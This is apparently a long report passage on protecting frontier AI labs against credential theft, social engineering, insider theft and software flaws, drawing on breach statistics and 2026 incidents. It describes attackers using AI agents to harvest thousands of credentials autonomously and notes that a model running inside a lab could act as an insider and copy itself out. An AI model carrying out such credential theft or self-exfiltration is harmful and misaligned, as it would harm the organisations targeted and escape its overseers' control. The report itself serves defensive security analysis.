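An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for session tokens, saved passwords and access keys. It may arrive in a fake application or a poisoned package, like the one that reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026. Personal devices are harder for a lab to protect because it usually can't choose or inspect what people install on them. The thieves who breached LastPass got an employee's password from a home computer, and an Okta employee had saved a work password to a personal Google account.

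Coding assistants have given thieves another credential to look for. Cisco's responders found that an attacker had searched the built-in password store on one infected Mac for Claude Code logins, though they saw no sign that anyone had used them. Hackers have also been collecting AI access tokens to run models on other people's accounts, Arghire reports (*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, 2026). The resulting charges are a minor loss compared with stolen model weights, but an infostealer that finds the assistant's login may also find keys that give access to the code the assistant works on.

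In the clearest 2026 case at an AI lab, researchers took OpenAI employees' login tokens from the company's discussion forum, although that attack began with a flaw in the forum's code. Mint quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that after this attack and the one on Hugging Face, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence. The engineers found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

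### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September 2026, Google described a criminal who broke into one organization's cloud and set up AI agents there that compromised thousands of other organizations' credentials in less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker set up the agents using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for finding and collecting credentials.

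The agents fixed their own technical problems and changed network addresses without a human operator. Their traffic came from the victim's cloud, so other organizations would have seen requests from a legitimate company, and blocking known criminal addresses wouldn't have helped much.

A person had obtained the first foothold and prepared the instructions, so "autonomous" describes the six hours of work better than the whole operation. The number of compromised credentials doesn't show how many gave access to anything valuable. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, called the operation a "mass exploitation campaign" in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). His description suggests that the agents took at least some credentials from badly protected systems without deceiving anyone. If so, code auditing by those systems'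 owners might have prevented part of the theft.

Google's account is most relevant to how quickly a lab must respond. If a key is stolen along with thousands of others, its owner may need to cancel it before anyone has worked out where the theft began. Google also reports extortion cases in which attackers stole AI models, prompts, source code and research, so some criminals already know what to look for when they have an AI company's credentials.

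### Cloned voices and ordinary ones

AI can imitate a person's voice from a recording, write a convincing message in any major language and summarize public information about an employee. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers were already using AI to save effort on research and social engineering in late 2025. CIS's *Vishing* reports that fake help-desk calls to US state and local governments have increased, partly because AI makes them cheaper.

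How much voice cloning contributes is less clear. In a survey of 5,000 adults that Hurley cites, about 36% said they had received a deepfake phone or video call. Of these, 29% (about one in ten of everyone surveyed) said the caller had posed as a colleague or employer. But people can't reliably tell whether a voice on the phone is synthetic, so some respondents may have been describing impostors using their own voices.

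Impostors can succeed with simple methods. In 2026, a hacker stole the personal data of more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido after phoning a customer support agent and capturing the agent's login on a fake page. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Troy Hunt's summary: "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." Dutch police later released a reconstruction with the hacker's real voice in the hope that somebody would recognize it.

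Voice cloning probably adds little to a call to a large help desk, where the person answering has never heard the employee speak. It is more dangerous when the target knows the voice, for example when a research director seems to be asking a colleague for a file.

AI's larger effect may be to increase the number of calls. Help Net Security's *Vishing campaign abuses Microsoft Teams to give attackers a foothold* describes a campaign that reached a little more than 150 employees between January and April 2026. Its operators had to handle them one at a time. An AI system that could hold the whole conversation might contact as many in an afternoon, although none of the cases here shows criminals doing this successfully.

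### What AI can notice after a deception

Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but Anthropic doesn't say what the model detected or how many legitimate transfers it delayed. This one success doesn't show that the method is reliable.

A lab could give an AI agent access to its help-desk records, login history and file access logs. A login reset, a new device and a burst of downloads on a researcher's account might each look normal to the team that handles that kind of event. An agent that saw all three within 20 minutes could end the session and have someone call the researcher.

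ElAhdan and colleagues also suggest simpler alerts. One example goes off when a program's credential makes at least 50 requests and retrieves at least 100 megabytes in an hour. Such an alert would catch someone copying model weights or a customer database. It would miss a thief who opened one short document describing a new training method, so the lab also needs alerts based on which files an account opens.

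### What each defence removes

| Defence | What it removes | What still works for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-bound login keys | Passwords and codes that employees enter on fake pages | Stolen sessions, malicious apps and help-desk resets |
| Call-back to a number on file | Callers who rely on personal facts or a fake caller ID | Control of the employee's phone number |
| Identity check in person | Remote impostors | A forged identity document or a dishonest checker |
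| Short sessions | Tokens that a thief uses or sells later | Theft within minutes, or malware that stays on the device |
| Access only from managed devices | Logins from the attacker's own computer | Control of an employee's work computer |
| A list of approved apps | Malicious apps that an employee might authorize | Stolen tokens for approved apps |

Hardware-bound keys remove the most common phone attack almost completely. The key may be a small USB device or a chip inside a laptop. When an employee registers it with a service, it creates a secret that it uses only for that service's real web address. At each login, the service sends a fresh challenge and the key signs it. A fake page has a different address, so the key won't produce a signature that the real service accepts, and there is no code for the employee to read out over the phone. A phishing kit in use since March 2026 could capture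 one-time codes and login approvals, but Okta found that it couldn't get past this kind of login, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign*.

Some attackers get around hardware keys by sending the victim to the real login page. Arab48's *مؤتمرات وهمية* (2026) describes fake invitations to events by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Victims who choose to register with a Microsoft account receive a code to enter on Microsoft's genuine site. The code belongs to a login the attacker has started, so approving that login gives the attacker access. A hardware key would work normally here because the address is correct. This login method exists mainly for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions, and labs can turn it off for everyone who doesn't need it.

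Short sessions are most useful against thieves who sell stolen session tokens. A token that expires after eight hours is useless to someone who buys it a week later. Short sessions do little against the phone attackers who start copying files within minutes. Very short sessions can make deception easier, because employees who log in ten times a day pay less attention to each request. Tying the token to the employee's device, as Okta recommends, protects it without adding logins.

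### Account recovery

People lose keys, break phones and forget passwords, so a lab needs a way to restore access to their accounts. If that process is weaker than the normal login, attackers will request a recovery. For example, if a help desk can replace a researcher's hardware key after a phone call, the account is only as secure as the identity check on that call.

ElAhdan and colleagues recommend a live video call in which the employee holds up photo identification and the help desk compares their face with the company's records. For sensitive accounts, they add a call to the employee's registered number or confirmation from a manager. The help desk should also refuse requests from anyone whose calendar shows them on leave. If video isn't possible, they accept a photograph of the employee with their identification and a note of the date and time. Image generators have made such a photograph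 much easier to fake, so it is a poor substitute for video when the account can reach model weights. Live deepfakes have also made video calls less reliable.

A careful help desk can still lose to persistence. Suppose its staff catch 95% of impostors and an attacker makes 20 separate attempts. If every attempt has the same chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A caller's real odds of success should be lower if staff record failed attempts and warn one another. IntelFusions reports that callers sometimes return to the same organization weeks after failing, so those warnings shouldn't expire after a few days.

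The lab can also reduce how often anyone needs the help desk. If each employee registers two hardware keys and keeps the spare somewhere safe, someone who loses one can use the other without calling for help. If one of the few people with access to the weights loses both, the lab could replace them only in person, at an office where a colleague knows that person. A researcher who loses both keys while travelling might be locked out for several days, but the lab could give her a temporary account for email and meetings, with no access to the weights.

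An in-person rule fails if somebody can bypass it. Administrators often keep an emergency account for login outages, and a contractor may have permission to reset accounts overnight. A code audit can check whether the recovery software enforces its rules, but it can't show whether a tired administrator will make an exception for a convincing caller. The lab can require a second person to approve every exception, and it can test the procedure with staged calls.

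## Insiders and contractors with legitimate access

Even if a help desk identifies every caller correctly, some of the people it lets in may misuse their access. An insider is anyone the lab has deliberately given access, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's engineer. When an insider copies a file that their job allows them to open, no software has failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define theft by where the information goes, not by whose account opened it. Under this definition, an employee who can legitimately read a secret steals it by passing it to someone who shouldn't have it. A code audit can check that a program enforces its permissions, but not what people do with the information they read.

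### Careless, bribed, planted and departing insiders

Careless insiders expose material without meaning harm, like the Anthropic staff who left draft announcements open to the public or a researcher who explains too much at a conference. Bribed or coerced insiders act for someone else. Planted insiders take the job to steal, and background checks are a weak defence against them because they may have spotless records. Departing insiders take material to their next employer or their own start-up, and some may feel they are only taking their own work.

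These categories overlap. An engineer might start copying files after a competitor hints at a job but offers no explicit bribe. The overlap matters for defence because a lab that starts watching people only when they resign will miss anything they took earlier.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. By June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer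 by copying and adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about these systems, so he didn't need to break into anything. An audit of Google's code would have been irrelevant, but other controls might have caught him. The US Department of Justice alleged in its 2025 indictment that he had uploaded more than 1,000 files in about a year, or roughly three a day. An alert for sudden bulk copying could have missed uploads at that rate, but an alert for any confidential file going to a personal account could have caught the first one.

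According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem he was at the office. Comparing badge records with the locations of his logins might have exposed this.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would. The judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison. He considered the standard range of zero to six months too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities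 tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding kept copying for about a year. A more careful thief with the same access would have been harder to catch.

### xAI's suit against a former engineer

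In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its chatbot, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer access law and committing fraud.

xAI alleges that Li downloaded confidential files in July, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI stock, according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk’s xAI Accuses Former Engineer of Stealing Grok Secrets for OpenAI*. It says he confessed in meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten note. He then gave xAI some devices and permission to search them. But xAI says he had already changed the password of an account that held stolen material, and that it later found accounts he hadn't disclosed. These details come from Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*,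 and they are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are accurate, even a confession within weeks didn't let xAI establish where all the copies were.

xAI also sued OpenAI and lost again in June 2026. The judge warned that xAI's argument could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about their past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. A lab can sue someone who takes files, but it will find it much harder to stop a competitor from hiring people for their experience.

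RAND recommends formal exit procedures for departing staff. In both of these cases, most or all of the alleged copying happened before the person left, so an exit procedure should include a search of earlier activity. For Ding, the search would have had to go back at least 19 months.

### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. On 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the model, a few members of a private online chat group began using it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic.

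The group still had to find the model, and it guessed the location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Mercor is the data supplier whose breach began with the poisoned version of LiteLLM. If the details came from that breach, a supply chain attack on Mercor helped outsiders misuse a contractor's access to Anthropic.

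Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group wasn't using the model for hacking. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems. The reports describe people using the model, and none suggests that anyone copied the weights.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic meant the contractor's account to have access to Mythos Preview. If not, this was also a misconfiguration, and Anthropic could have found it by logging in as a contractor and trying to open each unreleased model. If so, the software worked correctly and the misuse was letting other people in.

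David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to the model, and he thought thousands of their employees could probably use it. He also said that China must already have it, but his only evidence was that a chat group had gotten in.

### Fewer people, and two at a time

Lindner's point about numbers is easy to check with an invented example. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing or sharing it in a given year, independently of everyone else. If 3,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them does so is

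1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

With 10 people, it falls to about 0.01. This drop is the main argument for RAND's advice to cut the number of people who can access the weights. But everyone else then has to ask one of the 10 for help, and a simple experiment may wait behind other people's requests.

Two-person control goes further. When one person requests an action, such as copying the weights to a new server, a second person must approve it with their own credentials before it goes ahead. In the example with 10 people, the chance that at least two of them are willing to misuse their access is about one in 22,000. The real risk is higher, because people don't act independently. Someone who has bribed one employee can ask which colleague to approach next, and busy colleagues may approve each other's requests without reading them. The rule also slows urgent work. If a training run fails at 2 a.m. and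 the only available approver is asleep, thousands of expensive chips may sit idle until morning. Having more approvers on call shortens the wait but gives more people power over the weights.

Most researchers need to use a model but never need its files. RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommends giving them access through hardened interfaces. A researcher sends text to a guarded server, which runs the model and returns the answer. This works well for ordinary testing but less well for studying the numbers inside the model, because an engineer may have to extend the interface for each new kind of experiment. The lab writes the interface's code and can fix it, so AI code auditing can help by looking for mistakes that would let a user get the files.

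Limits on outgoing data make a large theft slow. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the lab lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold them. Copying the weights out would take 100 days, which would give the lab time to notice. But a 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method could leave in less than a second under the same limit. The limit would also delay legitimate transfers, such as moving a new model to another data centre, unless the lab had a separate procedure for them.

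Anthropic has described limits of this kind, along with a rule that machines may run only approved programs. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that labs use internally, notes that Anthropic enforces its limits through the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. An insider such as a network administrator might be able to raise a limit that exists only in software. The essay also warns that a model running inside a lab could become an insider threat and try to copy itself out. Limits on access and outgoing data would help against that too.

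### What the stricter levels ask of staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL2 to be a small burden and ISL3 a noticeable one. They think ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how the whole organization works.

| Level | Some of the controls on insiders | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Access by role, exit procedures, security training, protection for whistleblowers | Occasional requests for access |
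| ISL3 | Screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behaviour, temporary administrator rights, no personal devices or removable drives | Waiting for rights, and fewer ways to move files |
| ISL4 | Two-person access, reporting of relationships, review of publications, searches on leaving, remote work only from approved places | Delays to experiments and papers, and much less freedom to travel |
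| ISL5 | Security clearance or something equivalent, work only at approved sites, possibly on-site living quarters | Slow hiring, and few chances to combine ideas from different teams |

At ISL4, staff have to take holidays and rotate duties, because a colleague who takes over the work may notice something its usual owner has been hiding. The lab can also plant a slightly different false detail in each person's copy of a document. If one version turns up at a competitor, the lab knows whose copy leaked.

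ISL4 also forbids coding assistants that run on outside servers. This would be a serious loss at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, unless it ran the assistant inside the protected network. A frontier developer can do this with its own model more easily than most companies.

Screening is least useful against planted insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say such insiders remain difficult to detect even at ISL4, where the main protection is limiting each person's access to one compartment. They describe the security clearances at ISL5 as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

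Monitoring may also discourage staff from reporting legitimate safety concerns. The whistleblower protections at ISL2 partly address this, provided that employees trust them.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the frontier developers at roughly SL3, the level at which RAND expects a lab to stop most insiders. This is one analyst's judgement, and the labs publish too little about their insider programmes for outsiders to check it. The essay also treats Anthropic's mistakes in spring 2026 as signs of a low baseline, which is somewhat inconsistent with an SL3 rating.

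### Ideas that leave in someone's memory

Controls on files don't protect what people remember. Ding needed documents because a supercomputer's design runs to thousands of pages, but many useful ideas are short enough to remember. Suppose a recruiter asks a researcher why her lab's latest model was so cheap to train, and she gives a two-sentence answer to show that she understands the work. She hasn't opened a file or sent a message, so the lab has no record for a person or an AI agent to check.

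Two-person control can't help here, because the researcher doesn't need anyone's approval to speak. Reducing the number of people who know a secret helps, but it is harder than limiting access to weights, because engineers often have to understand a training method to apply it, whereas a team can use a model without seeing its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

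A stolen idea can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it in every model they train later. But they need chips, data and skilled engineers to do so, while someone with stolen weights can run the model at once. Many ideas also lose their value within months as other labs discover them independently. A lab might therefore accept that some small improvements will leak and keep its strictest controls for the few ideas likely to stay valuable for years.

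Written conversations can leak too. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions the case but doesn't say how the hacker got in. The hacker could have used a stolen password, a software flaw or help from an employee, so the case isn't evidence for or against code auditing.

### Cases that nobody caught

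The public record probably overrepresents insiders who copied files, because copying leaves logs that prosecutors and employers can use in court. Passing on secrets in conversation leaves much less evidence, and a company that discovers it may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly. None of the cases described here involved a proven bribe or a planted employee, but bribed and planted insiders have the most help in staying hidden. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that insider theft is rare.

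## What share of breaches begins with a flaw in code

Individual cases show that a route works, but annual counts of breaches are better evidence of how often attackers use it. One of the largest is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, a US telecoms company, gets its cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. It counts a case as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorized.

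Exploited software flaws accounted for 31% of initial access (an attacker's first entry into a victim's systems), up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing accounted for 16%, credential abuse (logging in with stolen or guessed credentials) for 13%, and pretexting (deceiving someone in a live exchange, such as a fake help-desk call) for 6%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that stolen credentials lost first place for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

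Software flaws now let in more attackers than any other single cause, so they are hard to dismiss as a minor problem. But 69% of breaches begin another way, so better code seems unlikely to stop most breaches.

Software flaws rank first partly because Verizon counts phishing, pretexting and credential abuse separately. Together, those three account for 35%, slightly more than software flaws. Without the pretexting category, which is new this year, credential abuse would have been 16%.

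The 31% excludes breaches that began with an employee's mistake or an insider's misuse of access, which make up about 11% of all breaches. Including them would lower the share that began with an exploited flaw to about 28%. Anthropic's public drafts and Linwei Ding's copying at Google would be among the excluded breaches.

Part of the rise from 20% may come from a change in the sample, because Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. In such a campaign, one group may use a single flaw in a popular product against hundreds of companies, and each victim counts as a separate breach. Verizon also suspects that ransomware groups invent some of the victims they advertise.

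### Figures that overlap

| Verizon's measure | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploited flaw as the first step | 31% |
| Credential abuse as the first step | 13% |
| Credential abuse at any stage | 39% |
| Human element (someone unintentionally helped the attack or caused the breach) | 62% |
| Third party involved | 48% |

Only the two first-step figures can be added together, because each breach has one first step but can count towards several of the other figures. For example, if a contractor's support desk did reset a password for the Marks and Spencer attackers, the first step was pretexting, but the breach would also count towards the figures for credential abuse at any stage, the human element and third parties.

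The share of breaches that involve credential abuse at any stage is three times the share that begin with it. For exploited flaws, the share barely rises, from 31% at the start to 32% at any stage, although the two figures have slightly different bases. Attackers apparently use flaws mostly to get in, and stolen credentials both to get in and to move around. Protecting credentials could therefore interrupt more breaches than fixing flaws, but often only after the attacker is inside.

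The third-party figure rose from 30% the year before. A breach counts as third-party if a supplier's product contained the flaw, if the supplier held the stolen data, or if the attacker came in through the supplier's access to the victim. A break-in through a faulty firewall therefore counts toward both the 48% and the 31%.

### What a victim's own audit could have prevented

A company that audits its own code can't expect to prevent anything like 31% of breaches, because Verizon says the majority of the exploited flaws were in vendors' products. Even if that majority was only 51%, just 15% or so of breaches began with a flaw in code the victim might have written itself, and a larger majority would make that share smaller.

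An audit would prevent one of those 15 only if it found the flaw, the company deployed a fix before anyone exploited it, and the attacker had no other way in. In data from companies with mature development processes, fixing half of the flaws in each of three common categories typically took six to seven months.

The 31% covers only breaches that start with an exploited flaw, and an audit can prevent some others too. It might find a password left in source code. If a thief logged in with that password, the breach would count as credential abuse.

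The same figures are more encouraging for vendors. Suppose a group uses one flaw in a popular firewall to break into 300 companies. Perfect audits of the companies' own code would have prevented none of these breaches, but an audit by the firewall's maker could have prevented all of them if the maker had fixed the flaw before shipping. If the firewall was already in use, each customer would still have had to install the update.

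Many of the products attackers target this way sit at the edge of a network, where anyone on the internet can reach them. They include firewalls, routers and virtual private network (VPN) servers, which let staff connect from outside. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's 2025 edition found that edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets of exploited flaws, up from 3%. It also found that owners had fully fixed only about 54% of these devices' flaws during the year.

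The 2026 edition reports that network devices were a target in 5% of breaches where the asset was known, compared with 1.5% a year earlier. The 5% is a share of breaches and the 22% is a share of exploited flaws, so the two can't be compared. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, attributes part of the increase to a change in how Verizon classifies remote-access cases. But Verizon originally published 0.3% for the earlier year, so the 1.5% appears to include that change already.

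Even well-funded security teams spend a lot of time on perimeter devices. According to Eclypsium, JPMorgan Chase's security chief, Pat Opet, said half of the critical vulnerabilities the bank had dealt with in the past year were on these devices.

### Flaws that already had a patch

Many attackers use flaws that are already public. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organizations handled flaws that scanners had found on their systems and that were on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025, the organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They fixed another 58% on only some of their machines and left 16% entirely unfixed. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32.

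A separate set of more than a billion records shows how long individual machines stay exposed. After a week, between 60% and 70% of the flaws on these machines were still unfixed, and after four weeks 35% were. About 9% looked unlikely to be fixed soon. A company can therefore update most of its machines within a month and still take much longer to finish, and a single unpatched server may be enough for an attacker to get in.

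Code auditing adds little once a patch exists. Companies are patching more than they used to but still falling behind. The typical organization had to patch 16 flaws from CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Organizations fixed 30% more flaws before they were added to the list, but the share of flaws fixed that early fell from 17% to 12%.

Some of the flaws that attackers use are old. Verizon identified a group of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) that attackers were using almost every day, and 80% of these had entered the public catalogue before 2024. Criminals who sell access to hacked networks were still offering access gained through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two sets of flaws in Microsoft's email server, two or three years after those flaws became public.

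Attackers also use flaws before a patch exists. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's research, puts the average time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attackers began using a flaw on average about a week before its patch or publication. The summary calls for some caution because it gives a higher figure for voice phishing than Mandiant does. The average can also mislead, since a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull it below zero.

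The two findings are compatible because attackers can first exploit a flaw as a zero-day and keep exploiting it for years after the patch comes out. Vendors could prevent the early attacks by auditing their code, and customers could prevent the later ones by installing the patch. Neither finding shows how much of the 31% comes from early attacks and how much from later ones.

Weak settings can take even longer to fix than software flaws. In Verizon's data on third-party companies' cloud systems, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. That figure comes from only 354 findings, so it is less reliable than the patching data.

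### Why other investigators get different figures

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Exploited flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year in a row, at 32%. The percentages cover only cases in which Mandiant could identify how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the share of exploited flaws at 22%. The company's *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* attributes 65% of initial access to "identity-based techniques" such as social engineering and credential misuse.

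| Dataset | Began with an exploited flaw | Began with deception or stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, excluding errors and insider misuse | 31% | 35% |
| Mandiant, all cases with a known start | 32% | 11% for voice phishing alone |
| Mandiant, cloud cases | 6% | 54% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 22% | 65% |

The categories explain only part of the difference. Palo Alto Networks groups together attacks that Verizon splits into phishing, pretexting and credential abuse, but Verizon's three categories still add up to only 35%. The samples probably matter more, because Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 see organizations that hire specialist investigators, while Verizon also collects cases in bulk from public campaigns.

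Unknown causes may distort all of these datasets. When a criminal logs in with a purchased password, the investigator sees a normal login and may never learn whether the seller got the password from malware, a phishing page or an earlier break-in. Verizon found that such access typically cost only about $700 for an ordinary account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. Mandiant also reports more cases in which one group gets in and hands its access to another. If exploited flaws leave clearer traces than purchased access, counts of known causes will overstate the share of breaches that begin with a flaw.

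In Mandiant's cloud investigations, as reported by SecurityWeek, voice phishing was the most common cause at 23%, followed by third-party compromise at 17%, stolen credentials at 16%, email phishing at 15% and insiders at 14%. Exploited flaws ranked last among the causes listed. Cloud customers have less software of their own that attackers could exploit, because the provider maintains many of the underlying layers. But anyone who obtains a valid login can use it from anywhere the customer's settings allow.

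Mandiant also says that the "vast majority" of successful intrusions come from human and systemic failures. This can be consistent with its 32% figure for exploited flaws because the same break-in can fit both descriptions. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a firewall that a company left unpatched for six months, the break-in involves both a flaw in code and a failure to maintain systems. Palo Alto Networks' claim that misconfigurations or "security gaps" contributed to 90% of breaches may also include break-ins that exploited flaws in code.

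All of these companies sell security products or services, and they tend to emphasize the findings that suit their business. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) leads with slow patching, and Tenable sells vulnerability management tools and contributed data to Verizon's report. Eclypsium calls the growth in attacks on network equipment the most important finding. The non-profit Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* concludes that the report supports the center's own list of security controls. This is a good reason to rely more on the percentages and their definitions than on the headlines, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

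### From the average victim to an AI lab

A frontier developer should patch faster than most companies and protect its logins better. Both measures reduce the number of break-ins, but faster patching lowers the share that begins with a flaw in code, while better login protection raises it. Suppose a company with average defences would suffer 100 break-ins, 31 of them through flaws in code.

- If prompt patching prevents 20 of those 31, flaws begin 11 of the remaining 80 break-ins, or about 14%.
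- If hardware login keys then prevent 30 of the phishing and password cases, flaws begin 11 of the remaining 50, or 22%.

The company is safer after the second step, although the share has gone up. So a lab can't use Verizon's 31% to estimate its own risk, or judge its defences by whether its own share is above or below that figure.

State attackers probably raise the share of breaches that begin with a flaw in code. In Verizon's data for finance and healthcare, espionage was a motive in only 2% to 3% of breaches, and 20% to 22% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. In education, manufacturing, public administration and retail, espionage was a motive in 15% to 33% of breaches, and 34% to 42% began with an exploited flaw. Six sectors are too few to prove that espionage causes the difference. Retail and manufacturing also had unusually high third-party involvement, so a few campaigns against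 widely used products may explain much of the difference.

State-affiliated groups were behind close to 15% of the breaches in Verizon's data, but they probably account for a larger share of the serious attempts on an AI lab. Their breaches are also harder to study. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, intruders in espionage cases went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases. By the time a victim discovers an espionage breach, it may have deleted the logs that would show how the intruders got in.

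An AI lab writes more of its own software than the average victim, so flaws in its own code could account for a larger share of its breaches. But a lab can fix such flaws much faster than the six to seven months typical elsewhere. OpenAI says it took hours to patch the flaws its auditing agent found. A lab that keeps much of its work in the cloud may also be more like the victims in Mandiant's cloud cases, few of which began with an exploited flaw.

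Only one of eleven reported incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI is known to have begun with an exploited flaw in code. In that incident, the theft of OpenAI's forum tokens, Discourse had written the faulty code. Two others began with poisoned packages, two with phishing by text or phone, two with Anthropic's publishing mistakes, and three with people who had legitimate access, though xAI's case is only an allegation. The cause of the 2023 break-in to OpenAI's messaging system is unclear. These incidents are only a rough check, because they are neither a complete list nor a random sample.

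None of the eleven is known to have started with a flaw in the lab's own code. That fits the ceiling argument, but a state that had used such a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret. A lab can most safely conclude that software flaws are a major way in, that most of the dangerous ones are probably in products it buys, and that flaws in its own code start a smaller share of break-ins.

### Data from before Mythos

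Verizon's cases end in October 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*, Verizon had also largely compiled the report by the time of the announcement. The 31% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how models of that class have changed attacks or defences.

Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) acknowledges the age of the data but says AI has shortened the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. The full report emphasises slow patching much more, and Help Net Security also favours that explanation for the rise in exploitation. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

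Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users against whom it had taken action for malicious activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI-assisted techniques they used for initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. These figures cover what the users sought help with and do not measure whether their attacks succeeded.

More capable models could raise or lower the 31%, since attackers can use them to find more zero-days and vendors can use them to remove more flaws before shipping. For products already in use, each fix is another update for customers to install, and in 2025 customers already took a median of 43 days to finish installing the urgent ones.

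## Whether attackers move elsewhere when code hardens

If a lab removed nearly every exploitable flaw from its own code, attackers might phone its help desk instead. Displacement means attackers moving to another route after a defender makes one harder. In the worst case, it cancels the whole benefit of better code. The evidence suggests that displacement is usually partial, but more complete for determined, well-resourced attackers.

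### The cheapest-route model

Suppose an attacker can reach a lab's weights by n routes, which cost c₁ to cₙ in money, time and risk. An attacker who knows these costs will take the cheapest route, so

cost of attack = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose that breaking into a lab takes 100 units of effort through a flaw in its code, 150 by deceiving the help desk and 180 by poisoning a package. The attacker chooses the code flaw because it takes the least effort. If the lab then audits its code so well that finding a usable flaw takes 1,000 units, the attacker phones the help desk instead. The audit makes the code ten times harder to attack but raises the effort needed to break into the lab by only half, from 100 to 150.

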